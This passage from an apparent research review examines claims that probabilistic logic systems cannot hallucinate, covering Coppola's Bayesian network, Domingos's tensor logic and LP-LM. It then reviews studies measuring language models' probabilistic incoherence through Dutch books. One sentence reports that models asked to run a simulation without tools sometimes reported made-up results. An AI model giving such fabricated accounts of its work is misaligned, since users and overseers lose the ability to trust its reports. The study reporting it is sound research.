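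Storing probabilities makes this extra premise easier to satisfy. In *Logical Discrete Graphical Models Must Supplement Large Language Models for Information Synthesis* (March 2024), Coppola points out that nobody can be certain whether Julius Caesar escaped from a pirate ship. A knowledge base that gives the story a probability of 0.7 doesn't assert it, so it isn't simply wrong if the escape never happened. But the 0.7 may be a guess, as Jack's 0.3 was when the modeller knew nothing about him.

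The word "knowledge" must also mean the same thing throughout the argument. In Coppola's 2024 version, support comes from the training set, but his system derives its answers from learned weights, and the two can conflict, as they did over the 0.78. The argument therefore covers only support from the knowledge base the system uses.

### The condition that the explanation be sensible

In the March 2024 paper, Coppola links hallucination to causality. He argues that a model can never hallucinate if it can explain why it gives an answer, "assuming that this method of explanation is sensible". He does not define "sensible", although the argument depends on its meaning.

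If a sensible explanation is one whose steps are valid, this argument has the same gap as the numbered one. "Jill can take penicillin because she has no recorded allergy" would count as sensible even if Jill had an unrecorded allergy. If a sensible explanation must also start from true premises, the model can't derive a falsehood, but only because Coppola has assumed that its premises are true. On either reading, the ability to explain doesn't settle whether a system can hallucinate. A language model can explain its answers too, and the explanation may be as false as the answer.

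Coppola also compares his approach with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds a relevant document and a language model answers from it. He objects that the basic version has to treat the document as the truth and cannot combine contradictory sources in a coherent way. Here a probabilistic logic system has a real advantage. Take one of his own examples, whether a shop has a product in stock. Suppose one source, which is right 90% of the time, says yes, and an independent source, which is right 70% of the time, says no. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the product is in stock is

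(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79

A language model can also weigh two conflicting documents, and current ones often do so sensibly, but their answers are not guaranteed to match this calculation. The probabilistic logic system gives 0.79 every time. Whether that is a good estimate depends on the two reliability figures, which the calculation takes as given.

### The Quantified Boolean Bayesian Network

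Coppola offers his own system, the Quantified Boolean Bayesian Network, as an example of a model that does not hallucinate. It represents knowledge as a graph of statements joined by factors. A factor is a function that scores each combination of truth values for the few statements it connects, and the probability of a possible world is proportional to the product of its scores.

An AND factor connects several statements to a node that represents their conjunction. It gives a score of 1 if the node's truth value matches that of the conjunction, and 0 otherwise. In the dating universe, an AND factor combines "Jack likes Jill" with "Jill likes Jack". These statements are independent, so the probability that both are true is the product of their probabilities.

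An OR factor combines the possible reasons for one conclusion, such as that Jack is lonely or that Jill is exciting. AND factors have no adjustable numbers, so the 2024 system learns only through its OR factors, which have a weight for each link between a reason and a conclusion. In the 2026 version, the weights come from words such as "always" and "usually".

The NEG factor, which Coppola added in 2026, connects a statement to its negation and makes their probabilities add up to 1. His example has the rule that all men are mortal and the fact that Zeus is not mortal. The 2024 system could not conclude from these that Zeus is not a man. In the new version, the NEG factor makes "Zeus is mortal" false, and messages carry this information backwards through the OR and AND factors to "Zeus is a man". Suppose Zeus was as likely as not to be a man before this evidence, and the rule has the strength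 of 0.99 that Coppola assigns to "always". The posterior that Zeus is a man is then

(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.01

The 1 in the denominator comes from an assumption that is not in the English sentence "All men are mortal." Coppola's OR formula gives a conclusion zero probability when none of its listed reasons holds, so anything that is not a man is certain not to be mortal. Suppose the knowledge base contains only this rule and the fact that Fido is mortal. Taken literally, the formula implies that Fido is a man with probability 1, since being a man is the only listed reason for being mortal. In ordinary logic this doesn't follow from the English rule, because Fido may be a dog. A modeller can prevent the mistake by adding a rule for dogs, or a small background chance of being mortal for some other reason. Without such a change, the posterior of 1 follows validly from the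 model, but it would surprise a user who had read only the English rule.

To answer a question, the program builds a graph outwards from the query. It adds the rules that could establish the query, the rules that could establish their conditions, and the consequences of each statement it adds. It then passes messages in both directions. After each round, it sets every belief to the average of its old and newly computed values, which helps the beliefs settle. It stops when they hardly change.

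Coppola's experiments with this system are small. In the 2024 paper, he trained the network on the 4,096 dating examples and then gave it new evidence. When he set "Jill likes Jack" to true, the probability that they date rose. The probability that Jack likes Jill stayed the same, which is correct because whether each likes the other is independent. When he set "Jack and Jill date" to true, the probability that each likes the other rose, as did the probabilities that Jack is lonely and that Jill is exciting.

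A second experiment used a chain of eleven statements about Jack. A coin toss decides the first, and each of the others has the same truth value as the one before it. When Coppola set the first statement to true, the information reached the whole chain in one round. When he set the last one to true, the information took twenty rounds to reach the first, because it moved one node per round and the graph has an AND node between consecutive statements. These experiments show that messages propagate correctly in graphs with five and eleven statements. Coppola supplied the structure of both graphs, so the network had to learn only the weights, and he did not compare the network with a language model.

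Coppola reports that the 2026 version of the program passed all 44 inference tests. Each test supplies a small knowledge base, a question and the expected answer, and the program passes if its probability falls on the correct side of 0.5. Coppola counts 22 patterns of reasoning in the tests, including causation, negation, time and spatial relations, but his table lists 23. Each pattern has one to three tests. All 44 runs settled within 20 rounds, and most took two or three.

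A perfect score means less here than it would on an independent test. Coppola says he thought of a pattern, wrote a test, saw it fail, fixed the program and repeated the process. The 44 tests are therefore useful for checking that later changes don't break anything, but they don't measure how often the program would succeed on problems it was not adjusted to fit. The cut-off also hides numerical errors, since 0.51 passes a test as easily as 0.99. Coppola himself lists hallucination-free inference at scale as a longer-term goal.

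He also gives two descriptions of the program's reasoning that are hard to reconcile. He says that it trades exactness for efficiency by using approximate belief propagation when he compares it with ProbLog, but he calls its reasoning component exact when he compares it with systems that mix logic into neural networks. The individual factors are exact, but belief propagation is approximate on a graph with cycles, so the premise that the derivations are valid holds only approximately in that case.

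### A transformer that performs exact inference

In *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, Coppola shows that the inference engine can itself be a transformer. He represents each node of the graph as a token with eight numbers, which include its current belief, the entries of its factor's table and the index of a neighbour. Two attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that copy information between tokens, fetch the beliefs m₀ and m₁ of two neighbours. The rest of the layer combines them:

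new belief = m₀m₁ / (m₀m₁ + (1 − m₀)(1 − m₁))

This is the calculation from the shop example, with m₀ = 0.9 and m₁ = 0.3. It correctly combines two independent pieces of evidence about the same statement when the statement's prior probability is 0.5.

Coppola gave a computer-checked proof that a transformer with suitable weights performs one round of belief propagation each time it runs. If the graph is a tree, meaning it has no cycles, the transformer reaches the exact posterior of every node after as many runs as there are steps in the graph's longest path. The messages that reach a node in a tree come from branches that share no variables, so they are independent. If the graph has a cycle, the same evidence can reach a node by two routes and be counted twice.

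The proof guarantees that the calculation is correct, but not that it fits the question. Coppola illustrates the update with the dating example, where the belief that Jack likes Jill is 0.8 and the belief that Jill likes Jack is 0.4. The formula gives a probability of 0.73 that they date. If they date only when they like each other, and whether each likes the other is independent, the answer should be 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The formula combines two pieces of evidence for a single statement, but here two separate statements must both be true, so their probabilities should be multiplied, as the AND factor does.

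He also tested whether a transformer could learn to calculate posteriors by itself. He generated 20,000 random graphs, each with two variables joined by one factor, and trained a small transformer with about 5,000 parameters on 18,000 of them. On the 2,000 he held back, its answers differed from the exact posteriors by 0.00075 on average. For one graph, the exact values were 0.7349 and 0.4366, and the network gave 0.7338 and 0.4346.

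This result is accurate, but the problem is very simple. With two variables, each posterior is the sum of two numbers in the factor's table divided by the sum of all four. The exactness proof also does not cover the trained network, which uses the ReLU function inside each layer where the proof requires a sigmoid. Coppola acknowledges the difference and says that the network learned to produce nearly correct outputs, but not necessarily by the steps in his proof.

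Coppola proved that every transformer with sigmoid functions, whatever its weights, performs belief propagation on a graph that can be constructed from those weights. He concludes that the difference between an ordinary language model and his system is "not architectural". His system has a declared knowledge base that people can check its answers against, and the language model does not. Most large language models with published designs don't use sigmoid functions where the theorem requires them, so it doesn't strictly apply to them, but his conclusion may still be right.

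If a language model built with sigmoid functions computes its outputs from its stored weights by roughly the same procedure as Coppola's system, the numbered argument needs more care. If any stored numbers could count as knowledge, the argument would come close to showing that this language model can't hallucinate either. To avoid that result, supporters have to require that the knowledge be explicit, so that a person can say what it supports. The protection against hallucination then comes from a knowledge base that people can inspect, and a neural network can do the inference.

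### Tensor logic and the temperature setting

Domingos makes a more conditional claim, that reasoning in tensor logic is immune to hallucinations at a sufficiently low "temperature". Tensor logic is his language for writing both logical rules and neural networks as equations over grids of numbers.

In this form of tensor logic, each object has an embedding, which is a learned list of numbers. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. If the embeddings are scaled to length 1, every object has a similarity of 1 with itself. The program extends conclusions about one object to others in proportion to their similarity. Suppose the knowledge base contains the fact that Jack likes Jill, and a third person, Jake, has a similarity of 0.8 with Jack. The program will then tend to conclude that Jake likes Jill, although no fact or rule implies it. Such analogies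 can be useful, but the conclusion about Jake is unsupported by the standard of the numbered argument.

The temperature T controls how much borrowing takes place. Domingos passes the result x of each equation through the function

σ(x, T) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/T))

Domingos says that setting the temperature T to zero in effect makes each object's similarity to itself 1 and its similarity to every other object 0. The program then draws no conclusions about Jake from his similarity to Jack. It can use only its facts and rules, which is why Domingos calls its reasoning purely deductive. Different rules can have different temperatures. A mathematical truth might have a temperature of zero, while a rule that gathers weak evidence might have a high one.

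The printed formula does not have this effect. As T approaches zero, σ approaches 1 for every positive x, so Jake's similarity of 0.8 would become 1 and he would inherit everything known about Jack. Subtracting a threshold from x first would fix this. With a threshold of 0.9, a similarity of 0.8 goes to 0 and a similarity of 1 stays at 1, as Domingos intends. The threshold must be higher than the similarity between any two different objects, so the system still could not tell apart two objects with identical embeddings.

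Domingos contrasts this with language models, which he says may hallucinate even at a temperature of zero. That is true, but temperature means something else in a language model, where it controls how randomly the model chooses the next token. At zero, the model picks the most probable token, which can still begin a false statement.

Embeddings can also introduce errors. Domingos first considers random embeddings, where the program decides whether an object belongs to a set by computing a score that is close to 1 for members and close to 0 for non-members. It accepts the object if the score is above 0.5. The score has a standard deviation of √(N/D), where N is the size of the set and D is the length of the embeddings. For a set of 100 objects and embeddings of length 1,000, the program would wrongly accept about 6% of non-members. With a length of 10,000, it would wrongly accept fewer than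 one in a million. Domingos suggests reducing the error further by converting the results back to exact zeros and ones at regular intervals. The derivations are then valid with very high probability, which is enough for most purposes but does not guarantee that the system cannot hallucinate.

Domingos's paper contains no experiments testing these claims. Tensor logic is not a probabilistic logic by default. In the 2026 journal version, he writes that Markov logic combines logic with probability, while tensor logic combines logic with embeddings. He adds that tensor logic programs reduce to probabilistic models under suitable restrictions. Without those restrictions, a score of 0.8 may not be a probability.

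### LP-LM

Wu and Liu (2025) compared a logic-based system, LP-LM, directly with language models. LP-LM stores English sentences as terms in Prolog, the programming language that ProbLog extends, and answers questions by matching them against the stored terms.

If a user enters "Bob runs", the program uses grammar rules to identify a subject and a verb, then stores the term run(Bob). If the user asks "Who runs?", the program identifies a question word and a verb and produces run(X), where X stands for the unknown person. Prolog then looks for a stored term that matches run(X), finds run(Bob), and returns the value of X, "Bob". For "Does Bob run?", the program produces run(Bob) and checks whether the knowledge base contains it.

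LP-LM uses probabilities only to choose between ways of parsing a sentence. Each grammar rule has a probability, and the program picks the parse whose rule probabilities have the highest product. For "Bob runs" the product is 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.0045. This number doesn't measure how likely Bob is to run, and LP-LM treats every stored sentence as true.

Wu and Liu tested LP-LM, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini on four prompts and reported the first answer from each. The prompts used two statements, "Furosemide causes temporary hearing loss" and "Fir trees can grow in human lungs". Wu and Liu paired the first with a question about what causes temporary hearing loss and the second with a question about what can grow in human lungs. They tested each pair twice, entering the statement and question separately and then in the same prompt. LP-LM repeated the stored statement every time. The language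 models mostly listed common causes of hearing loss, such as earwax and loud noise, and things that do grow in lungs, such as tumours and infections. When the fir tree statement shared a prompt with the question, all three denied that trees can grow in lungs.

Wu and Liu conclude that the language models hallucinate on simple questions and LP-LM does not. That conclusion is defensible only if hallucinating means failing to answer from the supplied statement. Even by that definition, Gemini's answer to the combined furosemide prompt counts against it, because the answer named the drug and explained how it damages the inner ear. If a hallucination is a factual error, then LP-LM hallucinated about the fir trees and the language models did not, because LP-LM gave the user a false answer and the language models corrected the false statement. A user who wanted the models to accept the statement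 for the sake of argument could have said so in the prompt.

Four prompts are too few to measure an error rate, and the models date from 2024. Wu and Liu also say that LP-LM handles only simple retrieval and cannot yet do any form of reasoning, so its derivations are valid mainly because it looks up sentences. The fir-tree example is still valuable because it clearly separates the two meanings of hallucination. LP-LM's answer is false even though all three premises of the numbered argument are true of it.

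### The wider case for explicit knowledge

Garcez makes the broadest claim in *Neurosymbolic AI is the answer to hallucination*, writing that neurosymbolic AI should create an AI "that will never hallucinate". This approach combines neural networks with formal rules. People supply some of the rules, and the system extracts others from a partly trained network, then puts them back into the network before training continues. Garcez writes that the resulting AI should also need less data, since one rule can replace many examples, but he admits that making the approach work for general-purpose models will take more research.

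His own example shows why "never" is too strong. The rule is that if it is raining, everything outside is normally wet, and he says the AI can apply it to objects it has never seen before. One of those objects may be a dry bench under a roof. The word "normally" allows for the bench, so the system needs either a probability or a list of exceptions, and it can get either wrong. Rules extracted from a network can also preserve mistakes the network learned from its training data.

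The best-known attempt to write down general knowledge by hand is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat and R. V. Guha described in 1990. Coppola says that Cyc could never annotate enough data, and argues that language models now make it possible to complete this work. In his February 2026 paper, he describes a process in which a language model would turn text into logical statements, the inference engine would check them for consistency, and the model would revise any that failed. Eventually the process would run without human involvement.

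This plan could solve the problem of cost, but it allows hallucinations into the knowledge base. Coppola accepts that language models hallucinate when they write logical statements. A consistency check will catch an invented fact only if it conflicts with something else. If the model invents a birthday for a person who isn't in the knowledge base, the check will find no conflict, and the system will then use a valid proof to derive the person's age from the invented date.

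### Where the objections apply

The premise that the derivations are valid may not hold for a large system, which often has to approximate because exact inference takes too much computation. An approximate posterior does not follow from the stored model.

Two other objections concern the premise that the system returns only what it derives. Some systems return a default probability when they find no derivation, and that number does not follow from anything in the knowledge base. Most users also ask questions and read answers in ordinary language, so a translation error can change the question before it reaches the system or the answer before it reaches the user.

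Someone can accept both premises of the argument and still object that a knowledge base can be consistent but false. They would reject the definition of hallucination as a lack of support, because they count a false answer as a hallucination however well the knowledge base supports it.

Apart from the premises, Coppola also says that his system does not hallucinate because it reasons consistently, so that the probabilities of a statement and its negation always add up to 1. How much this supports his claim depends on what consistency can guarantee.

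## What consistency the rules of probability guarantee, and how language models compare

A set of statements is logically consistent if they can all be true together. In the dating universe, "Jack and Jill are dating" is inconsistent with "Jill doesn't like Jack", because two people date only if they like each other. Similarly, a set of stated probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. When every stated probability is 0 or 1, coherence and logical consistency are equivalent.

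Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the statements turn out true, so checking it requires a record of outcomes. Neither calibration nor coherence guarantees the other. Suppose a town gets rain on 40% of odd-numbered days and 60% of even-numbered days. A forecaster gives those figures when asked about rain, but always answers 0.5 when asked whether the day will be dry. Half of all days are dry, so every figure is perfectly calibrated. But the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 0.9 on odd days and 1.1 on even days, and coherence requires them to add up to 1. A forecaster in the Sahara who gives rain a probability of 0.9 and dry weather 0.1 every morning is coherent but badly calibrated, because it rarely rains there.

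Coppola argues that his system doesn't hallucinate because the probabilities of a statement and its negation always add up to 1. This argument relies on a small part of coherence.

### De Finetti's theorem

In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti found a test for coherence that needs no record of outcomes. The test treats each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A system that gives a statement a probability of 0.6 should therefore buy or sell its ticket for 0.6. A Dutch book is a set of bets at these prices that guarantees the bettor a profit. De Finetti's theorem is that a finite set of stated probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes this theorem as a basis for testing language models.

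Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give the example of a system that assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. A bettor sells the system a ticket on each outcome for a total of 1.1, pays 1 on the winning ticket, and keeps 0.1.

Half of the theorem is easy to prove. If the stated probabilities come from one distribution, each ticket's price equals its average payout under that distribution. Any set of bets then has an average profit of zero, so it can't make a profit in every possible world.

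The other half of the argument is geometric. Each possible world gives every statement a value of 0 or 1, so it is a point in a space with one coordinate per statement. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these points, and they form a shape with flat sides. If a forecast lies outside the shape, a flat surface separates it from the shape, and the coefficients of that surface's equation are the stakes of a Dutch book. In the example, the worlds are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the coherent forecasts lie on the line segment between them, and the forecast (0.6, 0.5) lies off it.

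Incoherence also makes forecasts somewhat less accurate. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an older result that moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest coherent one reduces its total squared error in every possible world. Here, moving to the nearest coherent forecast, 0.55 and 0.45, lowers the error from 0.41 to 0.405 if the first outcome happens and from 0.61 to 0.605 if the second does. Nearly all of the error remains, because a coherent forecast can still favour the wrong outcome.

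### Why exact inference gives coherent answers

A system with exact inference calculates every answer by adding up the probabilities of worlds under one distribution, so its answers are coherent. In the dating universe, it gives a probability of 0.72 that Jack likes Jill, 0.288 that they are dating, and 0.432 that he likes her but they are not dating. The last two add up to 0.72 because the worlds in which he likes her divide into those two groups. Later answers will also fit these figures, as long as the knowledge base and the evidence stay the same.

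Exact inference also keeps answers coherent over time. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, call a model coherent if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after new data arrive. Suppose a friend is about to report whether Jack and Jill are dating, and the probability that they are is 0.288. The probability that Jack is lonely is 0.3 now. It will rise to 0.417 if they are dating and fall to 0.253 if they are not. The average of these two values, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.3, which matches the current prediction.

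If the figures didn't match, a bettor could make a Dutch book by placing some bets before the report and some after it. Approximate methods lose the guarantee. Reason and colleagues point out that restoring the match "removes inconsistency, not inaccuracy".

Checking only that the probabilities of each statement and its negation add up to 1 is far weaker than checking coherence. Suppose a system gives 0.72 to Jack liking Jill and 0.28 to him not liking her, then 0.9 to them dating and 0.1 to them not dating. Both pairs pass the check. But Jack and Jill can't date unless he likes her, so a bettor can buy a ticket on him liking her for 0.72, sell one on them dating for 0.9, and keep the 0.18 difference. If they date, the two payouts cancel. If he likes her and they don't date, the bettor wins another 1.

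Checking statements two at a time isn't enough either. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara each vote for one of two candidates, and a system gives a probability of 0.9 to each of the statements "Ann and Bob voted differently", "Bob and Cara voted differently" and "Ann and Cara voted differently". Any two of these probabilities are compatible, but with two candidates, at most two of the statements can be true. A bettor who sells a ticket on each statement collects 2.7 and pays out at most 2, making at least 0.7.

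### Which of a language model's probabilities to test

A language model has several kinds of probability, which needn't agree. Asher and Bhar use the probability that the model produces a given sentence. The second part of their proof that language models must strongly hallucinate concerns logical truths. Every logical truth should have probability 1, but there are infinitely many, and a distribution over strings can give probability 1 to at most one string. They also argue that a long chain of deductions becomes less probable with each step, even if every step is valid, until some unrelated continuation is more probable. They therefore predict that language models will accept losing bets.

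The objection to their argument about negation applies here too. The probability of producing a sentence isn't a degree of belief in it. A chain of valid steps has a low probability partly because each step could be worded in many ways, most of them just as valid.

Researchers who measure coherence therefore usually ask the model to state a probability. Some instead ask a yes-or-no question and use the probability the model assigns to "yes" as the next token. Either number can serve as the price of a betting ticket.

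### Stock forecasts from fifteen language models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) applied de Finetti's test to forecasts of stock returns. They drew 100 stock-days, each a stock on a particular date between August and December 2025. For each one, they gave a model the previous 60 daily returns, but not the stock's name, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range.

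They divided returns into large falls, small falls, small rises and large rises, with the border between small and large at one standard deviation of the stock's recent returns. These four ranges combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "any fall" or "anything except a large rise". Models received each question in a separate session, without access to their other answers. They collected 365,100 answers from 15 models across many variations of the test.

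They measured incoherence by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked:

profit(p) = max over stakes b of [ min over outcomes ω of Σᵢ bᵢ (ωᵢ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's stated probability for event i, and ωᵢ is 1 if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 otherwise. A positive stake bᵢ buys tickets on the event and a negative one sells them. The inner part finds the worst outcome for the bettor, and the outer part picks the stakes that make it as good as possible. This is a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. The resulting guaranteed profit is zero if and only if the forecast is coherent, so the test covers every rule of probability that applies to the chosen events.

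In one of their examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall and 0.3833 to a small rise. It gave 0.8167 to a return in either range, though the first two figures add up to only 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. The payouts cancel in every outcome, leaving a profit of 0.0111 per unit staked. The forecast's distance from coherence is also 0.0111, because raising each narrow probability and lowering the wide one by that amount is the smallest set of changes that makes the sum correct.

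Andrews and Sarkar did most of their work with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, just before the period they tested. With this model, the average guaranteed profit was 0.002 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding to four decimal places produces a profit of at most 0.00005, so it can't explain these results.

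That was the best result of the 15 models. The worst, from Mistral Small 3.2, was 0.199, about a hundred times as large. The test also included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were much newer and more capable than GPT-OSS-120B. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily more coherent, at least under these settings. The test doesn't cover models released since then.

The models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence. Their Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Still, the models came in nearly the same order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91. A model's coherence might therefore give users some indication of its accuracy before they can check its forecasts. But the correlation comes from 15 models on one kind of question, and some models' training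 data may have included the outcomes. The correlation also doesn't show that making a particular model more coherent would make it more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar warn that coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent, because the resulting probabilities fit together. A probabilistic logic system with exact inference would score zero on their test, apart from rounding, even if its knowledge base contained that absurd forecast.

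#### Linked events and irrelevant details

Questions with more logical connections produced more incoherence. In one variation, GPT-OSS-120B received the recent returns of two stocks and answered questions about each. It also gave probabilities for 16 joint events, such as a small fall in one stock and a large rise in the other. Adding the joint events raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024, more than the average guaranteed profit in the basic test.

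Part of such an increase could come from having more tickets to trade, because extra questions can never reduce the largest guaranteed profit. To separate the two effects, the paper compared sets of eight events. In the linked sets, the joint events together made up one of the simpler events, so the model's probabilities had to satisfy one more equation to be consistent. The profit was about 0.001 higher for these sets when the events concerned two stocks and 0.002 higher when they concerned two days.

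Irrelevant details had a larger effect. Some prompts included one of seven remarks from the user, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" or a mention of that morning's coffee. Most of the remarks made the forecasts significantly less coherent. The largest increases in incoherence, about tenfold, came from an uninformed guess that the probability was around 70% and from an expression of optimism. Optimism about a stock might conceivably contain some information, but the new probabilities should still be consistent with one another.

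Relevant information could also reduce coherence. Adding a count of how many recent returns fell in each range improved coherence, but adding instructions to count them and start from that count made it much worse. Naming the company and quoting a news headline about it also increased the guaranteed profit.

A probabilistic logic system has no such sensitivity, provided it receives the same formal query each time. The remark about coffee can affect the answers only if it is entered in the knowledge base as evidence. The answers may then change, but they will remain consistent with one another.

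Random variation wasn't the main cause of the incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions of a question 95% of the time, and averaging the repetitions helped only a little. Asking all 14 questions at once brought the guaranteed profit almost to zero, so the model could produce a coherent forecast when it was given all the events together. In separate sessions it made a new forecast each time, and nothing required the forecasts to match.

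### Coherence across conversations and question formats

Filbry and colleagues found a similar difference between separate conversations and a single one. They asked three models about future events, using 30 scenarios for each. Some scenarios tested whether the probabilities of exhaustive, mutually exclusive outcomes added up to 1, and others tested whether two descriptions of the same event got the same probability. The rest tested whether a broader event got at least as high a probability as a narrower one. For example, a film can't be more likely to get a rating of at least 95% than to get a rating of at least 90%.

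When each question went into a separate chat, a bettor could make a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues attribute the incoherence to the lack of a lasting representation shared across conversations. A knowledge base provides one, so two users who query it separately get answers from the same distribution.

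The number of scenarios is small, and people rarely need their separate chats to agree exactly. Agreement matters more for a company that uses thousands of sessions to make related decisions. One session might approve a loan because repayment is likely while another rejects a similar loan because default is likely, and nobody would notice unless they compared the two.

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models could update probabilities correctly as evidence arrived. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and supplied all the probabilities needed to calculate the exact posterior. Without reasoning, the models' probabilities soon drifted far from that posterior, and they identified the correct protein much less reliably than the exact calculation did. With reasoning, recent models came very close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B identified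 proteins as reliably as the exact calculation.

In a harder version, the posterior had no simple formula. The models identified the need for a simulation, but without a way to run one, they sometimes reported made-up results, which is hallucination in the ordinary sense. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python, it wrote a working simulation whose results closely matched the reference. A language model with tools can therefore get much of the benefit of formal inference, provided it identifies when it needs the tool and sets up the problem correctly.

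*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) shows why the choice of rule to check matters. The study tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, on 160 items. Each item had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. In many items, the model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each label, the study asked whether the label applied and, separately, whether it did not.

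The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Jev's totals were off by 0.064 on average. Qwen3.8-27B's were off by 0.122 when it wrote its probabilities out, and by 0.293 when Li, He and Li read them from the first token of its answer. With the first-token method, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. How coherent a model looks can therefore depend heavily on how researchers extract its probabilities.

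Jev did better on negation, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. A bettor who sold a ticket on each would make 0.14 on an item with that total. Jev also gave different probabilities for the same label when the question was multiple choice. Its violations of the negation rule were about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce, so they were not just noise. Li, He and Li also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly. That is good evidence about GPT-5 and negation, but the votes of Ann, Bob and Cara show how incoherent answers can be even when they satisfy that rule.

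### Training a language model to be consistent

These measurements don't show that language models have to be this incoherent. Developers could train them to be consistent, and several researchers have tried. Andrews proposes using the largest guaranteed profit as a penalty during training. A program can generate events with known logical relations, collect the model's probabilities and calculate the penalty without anyone supplying the right answers. The penalty also applies when the model gives different probabilities for the same question worded differently.

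Andrews recommends the penalty only as an addition to other training, since a model could reduce it to zero with any coherent set of beliefs, including terrible ones. Training for accuracy may also improve coherence. He cites 2025 work by Chandak and colleagues in which rewarding a model for good forecasts reduced its incoherence, although the training didn't target coherence.

#### Training on logical rules

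In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) found that the largest Llama 2 model answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. They then trained language models to give answers consistent with a set of facts and rules.

Their method asks the model about each statement in a rule and reads the probability of an affirmative answer. It then adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of truth values that satisfy the rule, treating the statements as independent. The training procedure adjusts the model to reduce

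loss = −log(total probability of the combinations that satisfy the rule)

Take the rule that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. Suppose the model gives "a daffodil is a flower" a probability of 0.9 and "a daffodil is mortal" a probability of 0.6. The only combination that breaks the rule is a flower that isn't mortal, with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The other combinations have a total probability of 0.64, so the loss is about 0.45.

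The model can reduce this loss by raising the probability that daffodils are mortal or by lowering the probability that they are flowers. The second change would be consistent but wrong. Calanzone and colleagues prevent it in their main experiments by including known facts in the rule. If the rule includes the fact that a daffodil is a flower, it is satisfied only when daffodils are both flowers and mortal, so both probabilities have to rise.

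They evaluated the models on BeliefBank, a collection of simple facts and rules about animals and plants. A score of 1 is perfect. The last column averages six scores, including three not shown in the table.

| Llama 2 model and training | Facts | If-then rules | Negation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, no extra training | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 70 billion parameters, no extra training | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
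| 7 billion, ordinary training on facts | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 7 billion, trained on negation | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 7 billion, trained on if-then rules | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| 7 billion, trained on both | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Training on both kinds of rule almost doubled the small model's average and raised it well above that of a model ten times its size. But the model trained only on if-then rules scored 0.98 on facts while giving the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. Making a model more consistent with one rule can therefore make it less consistent with another. Even the best model broke about a fifth of the rules, whereas exact inference breaks none.

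Llama 2 is a weak model by the standards of late 2026, so its starting scores are a poor guide to those of current models. The method's limits apply beyond Llama 2. The developer has to know in advance which rules matter, and the rules have to be correct. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that training on wrong rules could make a model worse, and that treating the statements as independent can bias what the model learns.

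The improvement partly carried over to new material. On a test about categories, where for example a dog should inherit the properties of mammals, training raised the average score from 0.53 to 0.65. However, the score for reasoning backwards, from a false conclusion to a false premise, fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

#### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy argues that the incoherence begins with next-token training itself. Suppose half the writers in the training text say that a tomato is a fruit and half say it is not. Each writer is consistent, but 80% of formal writers are in the first group and 80% of casual writers are in the second. A perfect next-token predictor will give "a tomato is a fruit" a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after a casual one.

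Both numbers are correct predictions of what people write, but they contradict each other as beliefs about tomatoes, because the user's style has no bearing on botany. A bettor can buy a ticket for 0.2 in one style, sell it for 0.8 in the other, and keep 0.6. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove the contradiction, because the model already predicts the text perfectly.

The proof is correct, but it applies only to the objective of predicting text. After training a model on that objective, developers now train it extensively in other ways, some of which reward correct answers however the user phrases the question. The theorem therefore shows where the incoherence can come from, but it doesn't show how much remains in a finished product.

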